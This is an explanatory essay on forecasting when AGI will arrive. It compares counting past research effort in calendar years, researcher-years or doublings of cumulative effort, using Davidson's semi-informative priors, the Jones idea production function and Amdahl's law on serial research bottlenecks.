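# Years, researcher-years or doublings of effort: how research productivity bears on counting progress toward AGI

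## What it means to count elapsed effort as trials

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it since the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, usually considered the start of artificial intelligence as a field, and nobody has built it yet. Some forecasters start from this record alone. They treat past effort as a series of failed trials, each of which might have produced AGI, and estimate how likely the next trial is to succeed.

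The number of failed trials so far depends on what counts as one trial. Counted in years, the field has 70 failures by the end of 2026. Counted in researcher-years (one researcher working for one year), it has far more, most of them recent because the field has grown. Counted in doublings of total effort, it has only a dozen or so. All three counts are accurate, but they lead to different forecasts. Preferring one means taking a view on research productivity, the proportional progress that a unit of research effort yields. If ten times as many researchers make ten times the progress, a year with a large field should count for much more than a year with a small one, but it should count for little more if most of the extra people repeat each other's work or wait for results that more people can't speed up.

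Counting years as trials gives 1956 the same weight as 2026, although research effort has been uneven across years. For the 1956 workshop, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for a "2 month, 10 man study", which is less than two researcher-years of work. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. For that summer, they hoped for a significant advance on one or more parts of the problem, which is much less than AGI.

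### Laplace's rule of succession

The framework comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, distinguishes p from the forecaster's estimate of p, since the two are easy to confuse. The chance itself stays fixed, but the estimate falls with each trial that fails to produce AGI. In the same way, someone drawing tickets from a bag with an unknown share of winners, and putting each ticket back, has reason to lower their estimate of that share after every blank.

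The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much smaller in the 18th century, with his rule of succession. Suppose that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Then after n trials with the same outcome, the probability that the next one will match them is (n + 1)/(n + 2). In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds on the sun rising tomorrow are 1,826,214 to one.

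Every trial for AGI so far has failed, so after n failed trials the chance that the next one succeeds is one minus the chance of another failure, or 1/(n + 2). This equals the fraction of trials that succeeded if two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, are added before the real ones. Without the imaginary success, the estimate would be zero for any technology that does not exist yet. Davidson counts 64 failed years up to 2020, which makes the chance of success in the following year 1/66.

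The problem is at the start of the run, when n is 0. The rule then sets the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the first trial before anyone has observed a failure, at 50%. Someone applying the rule at Dartmouth would have thought AGI 50% likely within a year and 91% likely within ten. Nobody familiar with ambitious research projects would start with odds that high. Someone who did would have no reason for doubt except the failures themselves, and so would still be too optimistic after 64 of them.

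A second defect is that the rule's answer depends on the length chosen for a trial, which has no bearing on how difficult AGI is. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### The general update

Davidson keeps Laplace's series of trials but replaces his starting belief with one that has two adjustable numbers. The first is the probability of success on the first trial, written 1/γ (1 in 300 if γ = 300). The second is the number of virtual successes, α, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that probability. It corresponds to the imaginary successes in Laplace's rule but need not be a whole number.

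The formula follows from counting real and imaginary trials together. Suppose the forecaster starts with α virtual successes and β virtual failures. The first-trial probability is the share of successes among them:

1/γ = α/(α + β)

After n real trials, all failures, the numerator is the same and the denominator has grown by n:

chance on the next trial = α/(α + β + n)

Since α + β equals αγ, dividing top and bottom by α gives

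chance on the next trial = 1/(γ + n/α)

Laplace's rule is the special case γ = 2, α = 1. (In the language of statistics, the starting belief is a beta distribution, of which Laplace's "every value equally likely" is one member.)

With Davidson's central values for calendar years, γ = 300 and α = 1, and the 64 failures up to 2020, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, or about 0.27%. Six more failures, to the end of 2026, lower it to 1/370.

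Sixty-four years of failure lower the estimated annual chance of AGI by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. The first drop is small because a forecaster who expects a hard problem learns little from finding it still unsolved. A forecaster who ends up with a very low annual chance must therefore have started with one, so the record since 1956 is weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than it may look.

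The number of virtual successes, α, determines how much each failure lowers the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, fifty failures lower the estimate to 1/150 if α is 1, to 1/105 if α is 10, and to 1/600 if α is 0.1. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising when the chance of success is 1 in 100, and the drop to 1/105 too small. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1, based more on judgement than on proof. Setting α to 1 is also practical because, if the first-trial probability is 1/γ, success has an even chance of coming within the first γ − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore equivalent to guessing in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years.

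That guess is the weakest part of the framework and the one that most affects the result. Davidson based it on the history of other undertakings. He listed 11 advances that scientific and engineering fields had achieved, with a median time to completion of 75 years, then adjusted for having listed only successes. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, and he thought these data were the best but the least relevant. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a yearly chance below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

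Choosing monthly rather than yearly trials hardly changes the forecast if the first-trial probability is worked out from the chance of success over a long period, say 10% in the first 20 years. There are then twelve times as many trials, but each has a correspondingly smaller chance of success.

The count starts in 1956 on the view that we learn little from the failure to build AGI before then. One could also argue for 1945, the year Davidson gives for the first digital computer, or for 2000, when computing power roughly comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Moving the start to either date makes little difference on the calendar count when the first-trial probability is as low as 1/300, because the failures it adds or removes barely change a probability that low.

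### What the method leaves out

Davidson describes the exercise as the reasoning of someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears only how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI research, and whether AGI exists. They may use general knowledge about how long hard technical projects take, but they don't know what AI systems can do, how researchers build them, or how quickly they improve. They also cannot use estimates of how much progress toward AGI has already been made, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, or AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive.

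Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI capabilities. People disagree about how to interpret progress in AI, and he wanted them to be able to settle on a starting point before arguing about it. But many readers consider the evidence he left out the most important. Laplace recognized the same limit in his own example, adding in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that the odds of the sun rising tomorrow are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out capabilities made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. AI systems have become much more capable since, and it is no longer obvious that including capabilities would lower the figures.

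He also grants that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, because research builds on earlier research and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1987. But he argues that the trials need not be taken literally. They are a convenient way of assigning probabilities to the total effort AGI might require, which could be ten times or a thousand times what the field has spent so far.

### Three ways to divide the same history

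The formula needs a value for n, and that requires a unit. Three are at issue here.

On the **calendar count**, each year of sustained effort is one trial, however many people worked in it. On the **raw-effort count**, each researcher-year is one trial, so a field twice as large runs trials twice as fast. On the **log-effort count**, each equal percentage increase in cumulative effort is one trial, where cumulative effort means all the researcher-years that people have spent on the goal so far. Davidson prefers this last unit to the raw-effort count, for reasons that rest on an economic model of research, and sets the step at 1%. (He also counts trials in computing power, which raises separate questions.)

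The "log" is short for logarithm. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it, so the logarithm of 8 is 3 and the logarithm of 1,024 is 10. Logarithms turn equal multiplications into equal steps, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Whether the step is 1% or a doubling makes no practical difference, since about seventy successive 1% increases make one doubling.

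An imaginary field has 100 researchers in its first year and grows by 10% a year for 30 years. It starts with 1,000 researcher-years of earlier work, the amount that past growth at the same rate would have produced. The table divides the field's history in each unit, then continues it for a fourth decade under three assumptions about growth, with figures rounded.

| Period | Calendar count (years) | Raw-effort count (researcher-years) | Log-effort count (doublings) |
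|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 10 | 1,600 | 1.4 |
| Years 11–20 | 10 | 4,100 | 1.4 |
| Years 21–30 | 10 | 10,700 | 1.4 |
| All 30 years | 30 | 16,400 | 4.1 |
| Years 31–40, field stops growing | 10 | 15,900 | 0.9 |
| Years 31–40, growth stays at 10% | 10 | 27,800 | 1.4 |
| Years 31–40, growth rises to 20% | 10 | 49,400 | 1.9 |

On the raw-effort count, 65% of the trials in the first 30 years fall in the last ten, and if growth continues, the next decade will hold more trials than the previous three together. The log-effort count gives every decade the same weight, as the calendar count does, while the field grows at a steady rate. If the growth rate changes, the calendar count still adds ten trials a decade, but the log-effort count does not stay constant. If the field stays at its year-30 size, doublings become steadily rarer, with 0.9 in the fourth decade and 0.6 in the fifth. If growth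 speeds up, doublings come faster.

The 1,000 researcher-years of earlier work affect only the last column, but they change it a lot. With 100 instead, the first decade would contain about four doublings. With none, the first day of research would be an infinite percentage increase, so anyone counting doublings has to assume that some relevant work came before the official start.

A first-trial probability also has to be set again whenever the unit of effort changes, since odds of 1 in 300 for a year of work by a whole field cannot also be the odds for a year of work by one person. For the log-effort count, Davidson chooses the probability so that an ordinary field gets the same forecast as it would on the calendar count. He takes the expected growth of an ordinary field to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. AI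 research has grown faster, and at his central figure of 11% a year, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as it would in the ordinary field. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021, therefore rises from 4% on the calendar count to 8% on the log-effort count.

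## What each way of counting assumes about research

Choosing a unit for the trials means deciding whether extra researchers working at the same time add as much as the first ones did, and whether further gains take more effort once a field has already made many. Economists combine both questions in one equation, the idea production function, and each way of counting corresponds to a particular pair of answers.

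### The idea production function

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced the equation to repair a fault in earlier growth models. Those models implied that an economy with more researchers grows faster, which did not fit the record of industrialized countries. The repaired version is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For a whole economy, A usually means total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI, using A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. L is the number of researchers working at a given time, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

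The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the speed, and if λ is 0, extra researchers don't speed up progress.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into percentage growth:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

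If β is 0, a given number of researchers produces the same percentage growth no matter how advanced the technology is. If β is above 0, percentage growth slows as A rises unless the field adds researchers. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 1, a 1% gain takes twice as many researcher-years once A has doubled.

Many sources write φ for 1−β, which has caused some confusion about what "harder" means. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help later ones. As A rises, a given team adds more to it each year in absolute terms, but not enough to keep the percentage growth constant. The absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1, which economists call fishing out. Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated the relationship for US firms and found that the production of new knowledge rises with the stock of existing knowledge. That is evidence against β above 1, but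 not against β above 0, which is all that the log-effort count requires.

### From technology to cumulative effort

Suppose that λ is 1 and β is above 0. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by A^(β−1) puts everything about technology on the left and everything about effort on the right:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = δ × L

Now add up both sides over time. The running total of L is cumulative effort, R, so the right side becomes δR. The left side becomes A^β/β, because that is the quantity whose rate of change is A^(β−1) × dA/dt. If technology and effort both started from nothing,

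A^β/β = δR, and so A = (βδR)^(1/β)

Technology, A, is therefore a power of cumulative effort, R. Doubling R multiplies A by 2^(1/β), however large R already is. If β is 0.5, A rises with the square of R, and a 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01%.

Davidson also assumes that each 1% gain in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% increase in R brings the same percentage gain in A, so it must also have a constant chance of producing AGI. The log-effort count therefore treats each 1% increase in R as one trial.

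If technology instead started at some level A₀, the result is A^β = A₀^β + βδR. The extra term has the same effect as A₀^β/(βδ) researcher-years of work done before the official start. Anyone counting doublings has to assume some earlier work, and in this equation that work is the effort that would have brought technology to its starting level.

### The four cases

The same steps work for other values of λ and β. If β is 0 and λ is 1, each researcher-year raises A by the same percentage and so has the same chance of success. If λ is 0, L^λ equals 1 however many researchers there are, so elapsed time replaces cumulative effort throughout.

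| λ | β | Technology grows as | An equal percentage gain in A takes | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | an exponential of cumulative effort | the same number of researcher-years | Raw-effort count |
| 1 | above 0 | a power of cumulative effort | the same percentage increase in cumulative effort | Log-effort count |
| 0 | 0 | an exponential of time | the same number of years | Calendar count |
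| 0 | above 0 | a power of elapsed time | the same percentage increase in elapsed time | Logarithm of elapsed time |

The last row gives a fourth, more pessimistic count, in doublings of elapsed time. If AI research began in 1956, elapsed time doubled from 35 to 70 years between 1991 and 2026, and it will not double again until 2096, however much anyone spends on research.

Two of the rows are familiar to economists. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho point out in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that λ = 1 with β = 0 is the growth model Paul Romer published in 1990, and that setting both to 0 gives older models in which technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. The raw-effort count therefore rests on the assumption that Jones set out to replace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues later measured falling research productivity across the economy, which points to β above 0. The value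 of λ is harder to estimate, and Erdil and colleagues often could not rule out λ = 0 statistically.

Values of λ between 0 and 1 are more plausible than either extreme. They replace the running total of L with one of L^λ. If a field grows steadily, trials become less frequent, by half if λ is 0.5. But trials also become less frequent in the ordinary field that Davidson uses to set the first-trial probability, so the two changes cancel and his forecast stays the same. Once λ is close to 0, though, the running total of L^λ is nearly a count of years.

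The table has no row for β below 0, where percentage growth speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers, and each researcher-year contributes more than the last. This case matters now because AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, so a higher A adds to the workforce as well as making further research harder. If the effect on the workforce is strong enough, anyone counting only human researchers will find a negative β. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, reaching that point would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it is increasing.

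### Steady growth hides the difference

When the number of researchers grows at a constant rate g for long enough, cumulative effort also grows at g, so the log-effort and calendar counts agree. Cumulative effort doubles in about 16 years at 4.3% annual growth, and in between six and seven years at 11%.

Technology can also follow the same path whether we count years or doublings of effort. With λ = 1 and β = 2, a research workforce growing at 4% a year produces technology growing at 4/2 = 2% a year. With λ and β both 0, technology could also grow at 2% a year, regardless of the workforce. A long record of steady growth in both research and technology is therefore evidence against counting raw effort, which implies accelerating progress, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two counts. Only periods in which the growth of effort sped up or slowed down can distinguish them.

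### Davidson's three researcher-year definitions

Davidson considers three ways of turning researcher-years into trials. The simplest is the raw-effort count. The second makes the number of trials in a year proportional to the logarithm of that year's workforce, so each extra person in a year adds less than the last, but work done in earlier years doesn't reduce the returns. He prefers the third, the log-effort count, under which returns diminish both within a year and from one year to the next.

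The table applies them to the imaginary field from the previous section, assuming growth stays at 10% a year. Only the comparison along each row matters, because the first-trial probability differs between rows.

| What counts as a trial | Trials in year 1 (100 researchers) | Trials in year 31 (1,745 researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 100 | 1,745 |
| A 1% increase in the year's workforce, starting from one person | 463 | 750 |
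| A 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Davidson prefers counting cumulative increases mainly because this follows from the Jones equation with any β above 0. Counting single researcher-years requires β to be exactly 0, and he knows of no evidence for that. Using the logarithm of each year's workforce gives plausible-looking forecasts but has no simple connection to the equation.

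The word "exactly" is slightly too strong. Suppose that the first researcher-year raised A by 0.1% and that β is 0.05. The starting level of technology is then equivalent to 20,000 researcher-years of earlier work. Over the next 1,000 researcher-years, the percentage gain from each one falls by only about 5%, so the raw-effort count is very nearly right for that stretch. With β = 1, the gain would halve. Evidence that β is well above 0 would rule out the raw-effort count over a longer stretch.

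He also objects to the forecasts that come from counting raw effort. If the workforce grows by 10% a year, each year adds 10% to all previous researcher-years. Once failures far outnumber the trials that the forecaster originally expected to need, the chance of success in the next year settles at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and would still be 9% after a thousand years of failure. Under the log-effort count, each year adds the same number of trials, so the estimate keeps falling slightly with every failure.

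The raw-effort count also concentrates the forecast in a short period. With one virtual success and 10% growth, the chance of AGI rises from 25% to 75% in only 23 years. The same rise takes about 800 years under the calendar count with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. Davidson finds it unreasonable to consider success so much more likely to come after 50 years than after 30 or 70 when nobody knows how hard the problem is. This concentration also explains why counting raw effort does not always produce the more optimistic forecast. If two forecasters agree on the chance of AGI within a century, the one counting researcher-years will assign very little of that chance to the first decades and a great deal to the last ones.

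These two complaints are weaker than the argument from the Jones equation. They apply to raw effort combined with a single first-trial probability, and Davidson grants that spreading belief over several trial definitions would remove the problem of permanent optimism. He also says the cumulative definition doesn't account for the benefit of spreading research over more years, which matters if some steps have to wait for others. He adds that, like the other definitions, it doesn't account for people joining a field because it is going well, which makes rapid growth in AI research itself a sign of progress.

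### If absolute gains are what count

Davidson mentions another way to justify counting researcher-years. Each one-unit gain in A, rather than each 1% gain, might have a constant chance of producing AGI, so that going from 100 to 101 counts as much as going from 1 to 2.

That would justify the raw-effort count only if β and λ are both exactly 1, a condition that Davidson does not state. With β = 1, the A on the right of the Jones equation drops out, leaving dA/dt = δL, so every researcher-year adds the same amount to A. If β is 0.5, A grows with the square of R, and the second thousand researcher-years add three times as much to A as the first thousand did. If β is 2, A grows with the square root of R, and the second thousand add only 41% as much as the first. This justification therefore requires as exact a coincidence as β = 0 would be.

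Davidson rejects counting absolute gains for other reasons. It would make a 1% improvement a hundred times as likely to produce AGI when A is 100 as when A is 1, and his impression is that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent in this way. It would also confine the forecast to fewer orders of magnitude than he thinks is justified, given how little he knows.

### Not knowing how hard the problem is

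Not knowing how hard a problem is can lead to the log-effort count, even without a model of research. In *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a talk at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) presented simple models for problems that might be easy or enormously hard. His examples, in an essay on the same subject, are an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and machine superintelligence. He supposes that solving a problem takes a fixed amount of resources, its difficulty D, and that nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

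The simplest way to express such ignorance is to treat every doubling between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y as equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If AGI might take anything from a thousand to a billion researcher-years, that range contains about 20 doublings, and each has a 5% chance of being the one in which AGI is reached. The chance of reaching it in the next researcher-year falls in proportion to 1/z, where z is the total researcher-years spent so far, because each doubling takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before.

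Failure raises the chance of success per doubling here, because the forecaster is sure that the problem will be solved before a billion researcher-years. Someone who reaches a million researcher-years without success has used up ten of the doublings, and each of the remaining ten now has a 10% chance of bringing success. In Davidson's framework, failure lowers the chance per doubling. Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and keeps that chance constant. All three approaches treat a doubling as the natural unit, and differ only in how failure changes the chance of success in the next one.

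The argument helps less in choosing between people and years, because it doesn't require the resource to be researcher-years. Someone equally ignorant of how many calendar years AGI will take could apply it to time and arrive at the logarithm of elapsed time. If the field grows steadily, the two forecasts are very different, because each doubling of effort takes the same number of years while each doubling of elapsed time takes longer than the last. A forecaster still needs a reason to think that effort is what solves the problem, and that is a judgement about λ.

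Partial knowledge of what the work requires also breaks the pattern. If the work includes a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort, any smaller effort has no chance of success. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point.

Cotton-Barratt makes a related argument about whole fields. Suppose a field has many separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the value of solving it. Solving all the problems in one tenfold range of difficulty then takes about ten times as much effort as solving those in the range below, and yields about the same benefit. Benefits therefore rise with the logarithm of effort.

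How closely returns follow the logarithmic rule depends somewhat on the order in which researchers take up problems. In one example from *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the last, and researchers divide their effort equally among all those still unsolved. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the return on a further unit falls by a factor of 1.4, where the rule predicts 2. With 200 such problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. The rule is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field. It also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, so it describes AI research in general better than it describes AGI. The paper cites drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research, among other cases, as evidence that real fields follow the rule.

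### Searching among ideas of varying quality

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) set out to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw possible techniques of varying efficiency at random, and a draw is a breakthrough only if it improves on the best existing technique.

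A simplified version shows why breakthroughs become rarer. In it, each researcher-year produces one draw. After R draws, the next one is as likely as any of the others to be the best, so its chance of setting a record is 1/(R + 1). The expected number of records is about 0.69 between the 1,000th draw and the 2,000th, and also between the millionth and the two-millionth. Each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same number of breakthroughs on average. A research workforce that grows exponentially will therefore produce them at a constant rate, which matches the pattern Kortum wanted to explain.

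The shape of the distribution determines how large each breakthrough is. Steady exponential growth requires the best techniques to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of techniques with efficiency above q falls as q^(−k) for some constant k. The best technique after R draws then has an efficiency of roughly R^(1/k). This is the solution of the Jones equation with k in place of β, so Kortum's model provides a reason why β might be above 0.

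But this model alone does not determine which count is correct. If AGI were a technique above some fixed level of quality, every draw would have the same chance of reaching it, and the raw-effort count would be correct. The log-effort count follows only if each percentage improvement is equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI, or if the forecaster has no idea how high the required level is. The model also assumes that draws are independent, so no discovery improves the quality of the next draw.

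### A constant chance per doubling

Davidson's central assumptions give each doubling of cumulative effort an initial chance of about 6% of producing AGI. If the chance is known to be exactly 6%, the probability that 11 doublings all fail is 0.94^11, or 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of success. Eleven doublings multiply effort by 2,048, so an even chance requires somewhat more than 2,048 times the field's starting effort.

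The possible amounts of effort extend very much further. If R₀ is the effort at the start, the chance that AGI will take more than R is

(R/R₀)^(−0.089)

where 0.089 is the exponent that makes each doubling reduce the chance by 6%. This is a power law, the Pareto distribution again. It gives a 29% chance that AGI will take over a million times the starting effort and a 16% chance that it will take over a billion times. The average effort required is infinite.

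A power law also looks the same at every scale. If the number of researchers stopped growing, doubling cumulative effort would take as long as the current number of researchers would need to repeat all the work so far. The chance of success over that period would be 6%, whether it lasted ten years or a thousand.

In Davidson's framework, the 6% chance of success per doubling is an estimate, and each doubling without success lowers it. With one virtual success, the chance of success over the 11 doublings is 41%, compared with 49% if the 6% were fixed. Very large effort requirements also become more likely, with a 44% chance that AGI will take more than a million times the starting effort. If all 11 doublings fail, the chance for the next one falls to 3.6%.

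### Whether equal percentage gains are equal steps

Every row of the four-way table relies on the assumption that each 1% gain in A has the same chance of producing AGI. But the size of a percentage gain depends on the scale used to measure A. For example, if a chess engine rated at 3,000 points gains 1%, or 30 points, its odds against a given opponent improve by 19% on the usual rating formula. Erdil and colleagues note that for some measure X of performance, it may be unclear whether A should be X, its logarithm or its exponential. They suggest choosing whichever version eventually grows exponentially when research inputs do. This is sensible for fitting the Jones equation, but it doesn't show that equal percentage gains on the chosen scale are equally likely to produce AGI.

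For AI, the gap between the two could be large. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a language model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and 2026. That is about 660 successive gains of 1%. Some may have made new abilities possible, while others only reduced the computing power needed for existing ones. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI code, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires, and allow that narrow capabilities could improve rapidly without similar progress in broad ones.

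Davidson replies that the assumption mostly expresses ignorance. Someone who doesn't know within several orders of magnitude how advanced technology must be for AGI has no reason to favour one doubling of A over another. The log-effort count also still works if the true measure of progress is the square or cube of A, because equal percentage gains in A still produce equal percentage gains in that measure. It fails if the true measure is something like the logarithm or exponential of A, or if A can keep rising while the abilities that AGI requires do not. A forecaster who has evidence of either should drop the assumption of a constant chance, even if the Jones equation describes AI research perfectly.

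## Models of research that must be done in sequence

The idea production function sets no limit on the speed of research. With any λ above 0, enough researchers could finish any project in an afternoon. But real research takes time however many people do it, for three separate reasons.

One reason some research must be done in sequence is that experiments take a fixed amount of time. A two-year drug trial takes two years however many teams are waiting for the result. Institutions add further delays. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics and biosafety approvals and data agreements between universities, which take many months, and peer review, where revisions can take years.

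Researchers also often need one result before they know what to ask next. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to build robots faster. They have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. A project's serial depth is the number of steps that must wait for an earlier step to finish.

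People also need time to absorb ideas before they can combine them into new ones. Blekhman notes that training a scientist to work independently takes years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model in which AI condenses existing knowledge and human brains recombine it. Condensing saves effort but can filter out information that later proves valuable, so faster AI progress slows innovation over a middle range of knowledge.

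AI systems doing research would mostly not need long training. Trammell points out that new copies of a system can start with the same knowledge as the old ones and share code and experiment logs immediately. But they would have to wait as long as human researchers for an experiment of fixed length to finish.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met a similar problem in the 1960s, when some proposed linking many processors together to make computers faster. Amdahl (1967) objected in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* that about 40% of executed instructions were data-management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential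 one.

His paper has no equations, but engineers now state the argument as a formula, Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work must be done in sequence and N workers divide the rest perfectly among themselves, then

speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

If 20% of the work is serial, 100 workers need 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 times as long as one worker, so the speedup is about 4.8. However many workers are added, the serial part takes as long as before, so the speedup can never exceed 1/0.2 = 5.

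| Workers | Speedup with 20% serial work | Extra speed from doubling the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 0.2% |

No single value of λ fits this table. λ is about 0.7 when the number of workers rises from one to two, and about 0.03 when it rises from 100 to 200. If research follows Amdahl's law, an estimate of λ from a small field will be much too high for a large one.

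Faster workers avoid the limit because they also speed up the serial part. If each of the 100 workers becomes five times as fast, the whole job takes a fifth of the time and the speedup rises from 4.8 to 24. Five times as many workers would raise it only to 4.96. Amdahl made a similar comparison to argue for better single processors. He estimated that doubling the hardware in a single machine would quadruple its performance, while two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware for only 1.8 times the performance.

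That route can stop yielding gains. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) describes how single processors improved enormously for nearly 40 years, until progress stalled in the mid-2000s and manufacturers turned to putting several on a chip. By 2017 each processor was about 20 times slower than it would have been if performance had kept doubling every 18 months.

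How much faster researchers can speed up a project also depends on what its serial part consists of. If it is thinking, faster researchers shorten it, but additional researchers do not. If it is waiting for an experiment, the ceiling of 5 holds however fast the researchers are, and only faster equipment or a shorter experiment can raise it.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but people with more processors often take on bigger jobs. In a note accompanying a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that scaling up the problem can make the serial share negligible. A larger research field likewise investigates more questions instead of finishing the same ones sooner. That helps a great deal if AGI depends on finding one good approach among many, but much less if every approach needs a long series of steps.

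Some bottlenecks have the same mathematics without being serial. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the research capacity of L human researchers with unlimited computing power, when AI can do a share α of research tasks and the rest need people:

maximum capacity = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. If extra work cannot make up for a shortage at all (σ = 0) and people must do 20% of the tasks, the maximum is 5L, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 25L. But the maximum is proportional to L, so twice as many people would double it. A shortage of human labour is therefore a reason to count human researcher-years, whereas a limit on how fast sequential work can be done is a reason to count time.

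### Running later steps early

Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting by preparing for every possible result. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes and each calls for a different follow-up. A large field could run the experiment and all ten follow-ups at once, then keep the follow-up that fits the result. Covering three steps this way takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments instead of three, and covering four takes 1,111. Each further step multiplies the number of experiments by about ten, so the number of steps a field can complete in one round grows only with the logarithm of its size.

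Taken to the extreme, the strategy is impossible. Trammell considers testing every possible version of an AI model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions, and storing them all would take a device so wide that light could not have crossed it since the universe began.

A logarithm also appears in a model from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It supposes that a fast-growing population of AI researchers divides up the easiest tasks to divide first, so that each addition to the workforce has less divisible work to do. With S researchers, technology then grows at the rate

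(dA/dt)/A = θ × ln(S)

where θ is a constant. Going from 100 researchers to 10,000 doubles the rate of progress, and doubling it again takes 100 million. Unlike Amdahl's law, the model has no ceiling, and it leaves out rising difficulty altogether.

If every 1% gain in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, this model justifies counting trials by the logarithm of each year's workforce. Davidson could not derive this definition of a trial from the Jones equation.

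### A chain of necessary steps

Serial depth also undermines the idea of a trial with a constant chance of success. Suppose a project needs five steps in a fixed order, researchers can complete at most one a year, and each year they have a 10% chance of completing the current one. On average the project takes 50 years. Someone who can see only whether it is finished will estimate these chances that it finishes in a given year, if it has not finished already:

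| Year | Chance of finishing that year |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 6.7% |

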